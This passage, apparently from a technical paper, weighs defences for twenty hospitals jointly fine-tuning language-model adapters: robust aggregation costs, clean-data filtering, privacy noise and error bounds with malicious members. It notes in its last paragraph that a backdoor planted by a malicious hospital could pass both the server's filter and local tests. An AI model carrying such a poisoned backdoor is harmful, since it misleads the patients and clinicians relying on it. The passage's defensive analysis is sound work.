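Twenty hospitals can do much more computation. Suppose they train the same 4.19 million adapter parameters. Checking every pair of updates takes fewer than a billion parameter comparisons, and if four hospitals are malicious, even SMEA's search through 4,845 subsets is feasible. Hospitals could also run adversarial training. With ByzSFL, each hospital would need about 20 minutes per round for cryptography and would upload 1.8 GB. This is practical on a fast connection if two hospitals that do not collude run the servers.

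The hospitals could also obtain clean data if they can agree on a trusted and representative source. The *Hammer and Anvil* combination needs clean data equal to 1–4% of all data, which is at most 80% of one hospital's share if every hospital holds the same amount.

Privacy is much harder to provide. Even with a trusted server, noise that hides a hospital's whole contribution would have about 100 times the norm of the signal in each round, because only 20 participants share it. The hospitals could protect individual patients' records instead, but this kind of protection lowered Llama-7B's scores by 4 to 12 points in the DP-LoRA tests, and the added noise would also make filtering less accurate.

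The number of attackers matters a great deal in such a small group. The lowest possible κ is 1/18 (about 0.06) with one malicious hospital and 4/12 (about 0.33) with four, so the squared error the server may have to accept is six times as large with four. This larger error is most likely to harm a hospital with unusual patients.

Each hospital can check for this by comparing its personalised model with one it trained alone, using its own test patients. If the personalised model is no better, the hospital can use the one it trained alone. This comparison would catch a general loss of accuracy, but a backdoor from another member could pass both the server's filter and the hospital's tests. The hospital's own patients also remain exposed to membership inference if the hospital trained the private part of its personalised model without noise and outsiders can query that model.
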